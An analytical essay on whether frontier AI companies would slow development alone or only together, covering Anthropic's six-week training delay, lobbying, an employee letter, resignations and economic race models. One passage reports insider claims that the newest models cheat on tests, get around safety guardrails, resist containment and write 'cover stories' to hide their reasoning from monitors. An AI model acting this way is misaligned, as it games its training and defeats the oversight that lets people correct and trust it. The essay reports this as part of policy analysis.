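| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each new frontier model | Slower research | Embedded evaluators, if their access covers it |

### What six weeks is worth

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that pace, the best score would rise by about 1.6 points in six weeks (14 × 42/365).

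Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. A five-point rise would normally take the field about 130 days.

| Delay | Points at 14 a year | Share of the five-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 11% |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 32% |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 46% |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 69% |

The six-week delay therefore corresponds to about a third of the progress in Anthropic's release three weeks earlier. These figures may be too low, because the old trend may be out of date. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If the index were also rising twice as fast, six weeks would correspond to 3.2 points.

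But a six-week delay probably sets capabilities back by less than the six weeks assumed in the table. Anthropic has postponed a training run without stopping research. Its staff can spend December improving the data and algorithms for the run, and they can use the chips for smaller experiments or further training of existing models.

Suppose, as a hypothetical split, that two-thirds of the 14 points a year come from better methods and one-third from more computing power. In six weeks, better methods would add about 1.1 points, so the new model would arrive six weeks late but that much stronger than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. It would be about 0.5 points, or two weeks, behind schedule. If Anthropic also had more chips by January, it might lose less. Anthropic couldn't recover the six weeks in which its researchers would have had the better model to help them.

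Lifland gives a much smaller figure, based on the AI Futures Project's modelling. The pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, by contrast, recurs with every new model. If Anthropic kept it throughout rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

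A delay can be expensive for the company and still postpone dangerous AI very little. Anthropic's customers will get the next model weeks later than planned, and some may go to OpenAI in the meantime, even if dangerous AI arrives only days later. The delay may still be worthwhile because of what Anthropic does with the time. For example, using the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the model would help even if the frontier barely slowed.

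### What carried on after September

OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week that it stopped training its most advanced models. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

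Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta seem to have announced no comparable delay. The day before Amodei's November essay, as Constantin notes, Google DeepMind credited the leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

The dates of the autumn releases show no sign of the slowdown that the industry's leaders called for in September, but the releases don't strictly contradict that appeal. Amodei wrote then that progress would "still seem fast", and much of the work on a model released in November must have been done before September. Models that the companies begin training in 2027 will be a better test.

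The companies' spending doesn't suggest a slowdown either. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing power. In early 2026 Google's parent company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion. These plans make slowing down harder, because the companies must pay whether or not they use the chips for training. They don't prove an intention to race, since they predate the appeal and data centres can serve customers as well as train models. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or almost $120 million a day.

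Anthropic raised its $81 billion on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. The money will help it build more capable models, and its new shareholders will expect it to. OpenAI put off its own offering, and Altman said this was because the company had so much safety work to do. *Fortune* reported in early December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months, which may have been another reason to wait, since a company with slowing sales would rather not publish its accounts. But Altman gave his reason in September, when the problem may not yet have been visible.

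### Lobbying for and against binding rules

A company that sincerely says it would slow down if the others did should want to bring about a shared slowdown. Lobbying is one of the few ways to do so, which makes it a good test of conditional support, though a company can fail the test without breaking any promise.

In 2024, California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic pressed for amendments, then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered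 his own company. The governor vetoed it.

The industry has since put much more money into politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. Meta set up its own fund to support state politicians friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

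Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause that same month. The two decisions fit sincere conditional support fairly well, because the company would no longer promise to stop alone but spent money to make rules for everyone more likely. Brockman's record is harder to interpret. In November 2026 he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence and shared safety standards, which are hard to reconcile with his earlier donations. But Leading the Future favours a single national framework, so he may have wanted federal rules all along. Alternatively, he may have changed his mind as the danger grew.

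In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, while Meta refused. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks.

The rules Amodei now wants from Congress, including the waiting period, would bind Anthropic too. In 2025 he campaigned publicly against an attempt to block state laws without passing a federal one. He also supports three other bills, which Mowshowitz describes as ways to restrain China. His support for them is poor evidence of willingness to slow down, because they would mainly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His support for the waiting period is much better evidence, though its effect on Anthropic depends on how long Congress makes it.

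### Are the delays costly signals?

Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as damaging, which counts against calling it a costly signal. The shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The rise of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion to the company's value, based on the Associated Press's figure of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, when the shares stood at about $97.

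A delay could please shareholders for several reasons. It might make a disastrous accident less likely, or persuade Congress that Anthropic deserves a say in writing the rules. A company that is able to wait also looks confident. But rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Investors may have bought shares despite the delay, because Anthropic's models had become startlingly good.

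The timing also limited Anthropic's risk, because it had already sold its shares and a fall in price would not have reduced the $81 billion. The company had a reputation to repair, too. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, days after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

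Much of Anthropic's work in those six weeks would make business sense anyway. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security protects its most valuable property, and better alignment gives customers agents that do what they ask. Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory implies that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. If he is right, that is good for the world, but it makes his sincerity harder to judge, because an insincere company will adopt safe practices more readily when they benefit its business.

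The delay may still have hurt Anthropic's competitive position. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 eight days after its release. Unless Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead of OpenAI's, it had no lead to lose in late November, and six weeks could put it behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively. Investors may have underestimated how much.

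The transfer of senior researchers is more convincing evidence of sincerity than the delay. An insincere company could announce a training delay that would have happened anyway, and few outsiders would know. It would be much less willing to take its best researchers off model-building indefinitely, because that would delay every later model. It might quietly move them back, but more than 100 employees would notice.

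Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term. He says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

January will be a harder test of Anthropic's sincerity. The company has said that it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready. If OpenAI or Google has released a clearly better model by then and Anthropic's customers are leaving, another six weeks would be very expensive, and an insincere company would avoid that expense by declaring the work ready even if it wasn't.

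## What employees and researchers say about slowing alone

Anthropic's employees will know before anyone else whether the company's safety work is really finished in January. Staff at several frontier developers have already spoken out about the AI race, often with more alarm than their chief executives. But those who propose a remedy mostly want a slowdown that includes everyone, which is also what the executives say they want.

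### What the employees' letter asks for

Employees of AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they think society "may need the option to buy time". They write that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier.

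The letter's signatories ask nothing of the companies, so a lab could endorse the letter and go on training. OpenAI endorsed it, and its chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety signed it. On 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). This broke no promise, because the signatories wanted someone to develop a means of slowing AI but did not ask anyone to use it. Deseret News (2026) missed this distinction and summarised the request as "Slow down the development of AI models" until humans can control them.

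Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording was wise because it let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signatories were "softpedaling" the danger.

Signatories' comments show that people with quite different views signed the same wording. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who goes by viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested starting with just the United States and China.

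Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, came closest to the question of acting alone when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that everyone must therefore coordinate. This describes how companies behave and leaves open whether one should stop anyway.

### Who signed, and what a signature costs

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By mid-August it had 1,376. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the signatories as "more than 1,300 computer scientists", though they also include executives such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

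Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask from launch day, which uses LinkedIn for the size of each workforce.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares don't measure approval, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed or may not have heard about the letter yet. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the letter probably had more support among influential people than the table suggests.

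Anthropic's share is about five times Google DeepMind's. Anthropic may hire more people who worry about AI, but its chief executive had also signed, which made signing safe for its other employees and may have made it feel expected.

Signing a letter is better evidence of an employee's conviction when the employer objects to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this letter, and OpenAI helped shape its language, so most signatories were publicly agreeing with their employers. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was the one company conspicuously missing, and a signature from an employee there would have been stronger evidence.

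The anonymous signatures are harder to interpret. Some signatories presumably feared trouble at work, even though two of the main employers supported the letter. Others may just have wanted to avoid attention. The commentator Roon says he signed with his real name, but the organisers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as Roon.

### Staff who fear the newest models

Employees have been blunter when reporters did not print their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control.

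Mills gives two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and as models become more capable, they get better at cheating on those tests, including by getting around safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. If Mills is right, a developer that delays a model to make it safer may struggle to tell whether the delay has worked.

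Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems. Others want companies to stop training new models entirely, and staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Of these proposals, only a halt to training would directly slow the growth of capabilities. Mills writes that "companies" should stop, so it is unclear whether any of her sources would want their own company to stop first.

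OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining for security reasons. If this was the six-week delay that Amodei announced six days later, the article can't have caused it, because Anthropic had decided on it before publication.

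Two dozen sources are too few to show what "many" employees think at companies that together employ about 16,000 people, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Readers also can't check whether a source works on safety, owns shares or has fallen out with a manager. But an anonymous employee can contradict the chief executive without losing their job, a risk few signatories of the July letter had to take. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't deny that their staff are worried.

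Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Multiple employees also thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which conflicts with what some colleagues had said under their own names in September.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

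That belief is the main argument against slowing alone, and Coxon rejected it. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his view that rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". But he didn't ask Anthropic to stop by itself. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Nolan reported that in November Coxon spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters at a protest for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

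Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so that equity hardly explains the post. His decision to give up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said.

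This is weaker evidence about Coxon's former colleagues. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He did hear senior people express fears in private that they toned down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supports his account in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admits that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

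Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the anonymous employees who told Mills that executives were out of touch were wrong, at least about Anthropic. Marks and Hubinger both had a reason to defend their employer, but it would be unusual to defend a company by saying publicly that its products might cause human extinction.

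All this makes it more likely that Anthropic's leaders are sincerely afraid, but it doesn't show that they would slow down if others did. Marks says companies keep building because they fear "less responsible" competitors and because they are under commercial pressure, and an honest, frightened executive could feel both. The fear would mostly disappear if the competitors slowed down too, as in an assurance game. The commercial pressure might remain, because a company could win its rivals' customers by racing while they waited, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

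### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that if his former colleagues stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. A company deciding whether to slow down faces much the same dilemma.

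Benton thinks just holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. He believes researchers can build the technical mechanisms for this, but that political will and legal protection are missing. He doubts that political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio 2026). He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He also expected government regulation to arrive too late.

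Bengio rejects the claim that America must beat China, or that one company must beat the rest, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. This weakens the argument that a careful company must stay in the race to keep a careless one from winning. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 18% if the careful company wins and 20% if the careless one does, and each is equally likely to win. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises only from 19% to 20%, and a little more caution from its rival could cancel that increase.

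Bengio was unimpressed by the leaders' speeches. A week after Altman told the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us", Bengio wrote that the chief executives' conduct was not that of "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He grants that shareholders, profits and the race put real constraints on them, so they may want a slower pace and still have convinced themselves that they can't choose one.

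Bengio was also recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacks "time, and people like you". That gives him an interest in the answer, though he probably founded LawZero because he believed in it.

The usual reply is that if worried people leave, they weaken the companies most likely to be careful. Bengio concedes that staff have far more information and resources than the public does. In a forum discussion from well before 2026, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, one commenter wanted idealistic people to reconsider giving their careers to such companies. Another answered that it was not "remotely obvious" that safety research there was just for show. Others have moved in the opposite direction to Benton, including Carlsmith (2025), who announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*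 that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

This reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure probably slowed Anthropic very slightly, if at all. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may build equally capable models with less protection. The case for keeping access to information is also weaker now, because Benton was leaving for METR, the kind of outside organisation Amodei wants to embed inside Anthropic.

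Departures also change who is left to argue for a delay. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would support slowing down alone. If 100 of them resign and nobody replaces them, support among the rest falls from 30% to about 22%. But executives may listen more carefully to people who might quit. Amodei believes recruits can push companies towards responsible practices by turning down job offers. If so, employees who resign and explain why should be able to do the same. His essay calling for a slowdown came out four days after Coxon's resignation, though he may have been planning it already.

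### What surveys have asked

A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking people who had not volunteered their opinions. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers to pause together when tests reveal danger, cites one with 51 expert respondents. Of these, 93% agreed that "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and 98% thought labs should test for such capabilities.

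The statement doesn't mention rivals, so the respondents who appear to overwhelmingly support a pause may have had different pauses in mind. One might have imagined a single lab stopping after a frightening test result, and another all the labs stopping together. The phrase "sufficiently dangerous" also makes the statement hard to reject, since anyone who opposes a particular pause can say the danger wasn't sufficient. The survey dates from around 2023, when few of these experts had seen an AI agent break into another company.

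Surveys about risk don't show whether researchers support slowing alone either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Someone who gives either answer might support slowing alone, slowing together or not slowing at all.

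A better survey would divide employees at random into three groups. It would ask the first whether their company should pause for six months, the second whether it should pause if its main rivals did too, and the third whether it should pause even if its rivals did not. The gap between the second and third groups would measure how much support depends on what rivals do. A fourth group could get the second question with China added to the list of rivals. The survey would still measure only what employees want, and their chief executives might decide otherwise.

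## Models of when a company gains from slowing down

A company that would slow down only if its rivals did has to judge how likely it is that they will. The payoffs in the two tables for companies A and B determine how sure A needs to be that B will slow down.

### How likely a rival's restraint must be

Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3, the same threshold as before.

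In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff from racing while B slows is 5 instead of 3. The condition for A to slow becomes 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no assurance that B will slow would make A slow.

A large enough shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose joint restraint is safe, but if either company races, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − d), and racing together is worth 2(1 − d). Once d passes 20%, racing alone is worth less than the 4 from joint restraint. A then does better by restraining if it thinks the probability that B will also restrain is greater than 2(1 − d)/(1 + 3d).

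| Chance of disaster if anyone races | A races alone | Both race | How likely B's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 2.0 | No probability is enough |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 100% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 12% |

Even at 80%, A would not slow if it were sure that B would race, because in the example, disaster is as likely with one racer as with two, and a company that falls behind gets nothing. A can gain from slowing alone if its restraint lowers the total risk or if coming second is bearable.

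### Racing by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

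A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so a team takes more risk when there are more teams or more enmity.

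Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
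| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Knowledge adds to the danger here because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. When every team knows its own and its rivals' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the leader gives up exactly its lead for safety, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead builds an AI that is only 30% likely to be safe, and one that is 0.6 ahead builds an AI that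 is 60% likely to be safe.

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. The result seems to count against opening AI companies to inspection, but the model omits one benefit of it. Besides showing a company its rival's capability, and so how close the race is, inspection can show the rival's conduct, which lets the company slow when the rival slows and speed up when the rival cheats. Including this benefit requires a model in which companies act over time.

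### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026 in response to Amodei's essay. The paper models when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any government making them.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits occurs at some hazard rate, which may grow with the distance from the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain above it until the threshold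 catches up.

Company i's profits at any moment are exp(αA_i − βA_j), where j is its rival. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both race, each company's profits grow at rate α − β.

Now let α − β = 0.10 a year and g = 0.5, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. If both companies pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety does, profits grow by 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year, without risk. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but the companies may lose everything. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so pacing is better for the pair once the yearly hazard exceeds 0.05, or about a 4.9% chance of disaster each year.

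With a discount rate of 15%, pacing from the threshold is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current yearly profits. Racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) times current yearly profits, where λ is the hazard. This multiple is 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02, 10 at 0.05 and 7.7 at 0.08.

Each company may not do what is best for the pair, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out when pacing and racing are equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its own behaviour. They find two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The first is the same as in the joint comparison above. The second is higher because a company that slows while its rival always races loses the benefit of its own progress but is still harmed by the rival's. If g = 0.5, α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15.

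| Yearly hazard | Equilibrium | Is "I would pace if you did" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only | No, because either company would gain by racing ahead |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing | Yes, but each also races if it expects the other to |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only | Yes, and a leader can gain by slowing for a while even if the rival keeps racing |

Below both cutoffs, an offer of conditional support is cheap talk if it comes from a company that cares only about profit. Between them, the companies are in something like an assurance game, and a leader that offers conditional support but refuses to slow alone may be sincere. Above both, a company with a lead should give up some of it whatever its rival does, because avoiding the disaster matters more than keeping the whole lead.

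A company that slows down first need not lose much if its rival doesn't follow. In one of the paper's examples, set between the cutoffs, a slightly more advanced company slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, and then races because the rival never slowed. It ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because a company then gives up little growth by keeping pace with safety. Companies that care more about the distant future are also more willing to keep pace, except when the hazard is constant.

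The companies may also start pacing too late. If they are already above the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, earning no growth and still running the risk while they wait. With a hazard of 0.08 and the other numbers above, they would wait up to about 2.3 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would do better to race, even though pacing from the start would have been best.

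### Going first and being seen

A company that pauses alone still has some protection from its rival's self-interest. If company 2 pauses, company 1 takes the lead, but it has reason to let safety catch up because a disaster would end its own profits too. This also protects company 2. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive a minimum payoff that company 2 can count on. Company 1 can then rely on company 2's minimum when it considers pausing at an earlier date, and repeating the argument raises the minimum towards a limit. Neither company can receive less than this limit in any equilibrium, which also caps the probability of disaster by any given date.

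The minimum is at least what a company could secure by racing, but it may be no higher. The cap on disaster also holds only if safety advances at more than half of racing speed and companies discount future profits at a rate above α. The result therefore weakens the claim that pausing alone must be ruinous, but it does not prove that a company gains by doing so.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines why each company would rather stop second. It starts from what Hassabis and Amodei said in January about a slower pace. In the model, stopping is permanent and ends any further risk. If the companies see each other's choices immediately, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if its rival were no longer advancing. A company that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and stop as well.

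If companies learn very slowly whether a rival has stopped, a race can remain stable forever, because a company that stops can't expect the other to follow in time. When they learn sooner, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, gaining a little ground while it waits.

The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. When the companies already prefer joint restraint, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, but they may either stop at once or race to disaster if trust is moderate. Quicker detection can make the outcome worse before it makes it better, because it also means a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

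Pacing is harder when companies can hide new AI models. In a variant of the September model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new AI model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a company that has agreed to pace can secretly race and build a lead, and its rival then responds too late to erase all of it.

With the numbers used so far, I calculate that pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to about 1.0 year if the hazard is 0.06, and about 3.1 years if it is 0.08. Those limits look generous for companies that usually keep models to themselves for months, but they would shrink to about 5 weeks and 16 weeks if recursive self-improvement made every rate in the example, including the hazard, ten times higher. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, so secrecy no longer matters.

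Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress through an embedded evaluator, which is an argument for having such evaluators. The evaluators would then have to let rivals know how fast the company is advancing, as well as check its safety commitments. The company may be much less willing to share its rate of progress than information about its safety commitments.

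### Spending a lead

A follower that learns mostly by copying slows down as it gets close, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses this to calculate how long a leader can stop before a rival catches up. Let u be the speed at which the follower gains by copying, divided by the speed of its own research. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt catches up in (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead. If it gets about 80% of its progress from copying, u is roughly 4, and it takes about 12 months to close a six-month lead.

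American companies probably depend less on copying each other. If half of a rival's progress came from copying, u would be 1 and a two-month lead would last about 2.8 months. If Anthropic had a two-month lead, its six-week delay would fit well within that time, but a company level with its rival has no lead to extend.

Gan then estimates what happens if a leading country slows while a follower six months behind keeps racing. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because that country's AI can protect everyone.

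| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the follower also runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the computing power to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows only when the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

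If the danger ends once the first company has built its AI, the leader can cut the risk to 29% by spending its lead on safety, almost as low as the 27% from a joint 12-month pause. Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody is badly wrong in this case. It is close to right if the follower's AI stays dangerous, because pausing alone then achieves very little.

The risk ceiling backfires because it delays the leader late in the process, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up by building a system that is equally powerful but less safe. The leader therefore does best to use its lead early, for safety research, but a rule that responds only to danger would tend to use it late.

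These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes most of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. Given that assumption, it follows naturally that a year's pause helps. If safety research were slower, using the lead to pause would reduce the danger much less.

### When there are more than two companies

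Whether one company's pause lowers the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the most advanced company's position, so a follower that pauses does not reduce it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), every company can cause the catastrophe, so even a follower's restraint removes some risk.

In Gan's model, three labs compete for commercial leadership during a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. The labs race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If one lab adopted that pace and the other two kept theirs, the risk would be about 61% on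 the same figures. The rivals slow somewhat in response, but Gan finds that one lab's restraint still achieves much less than a common rule.

The three labs race because each counts only the damage to its own stake and because each wants to arrive first. In the main case, removing only the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest closes a smaller share of the gap if the labs already count the damage to one another's stakes.

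Gan assumes that labs put half their computing power into research and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so, so the result doesn't show that real labs race mainly for the prize. The figure shows how strongly labs must want to win if they understand a danger this large and race anyway. If they think the danger is smaller, a much weaker incentive may be enough.

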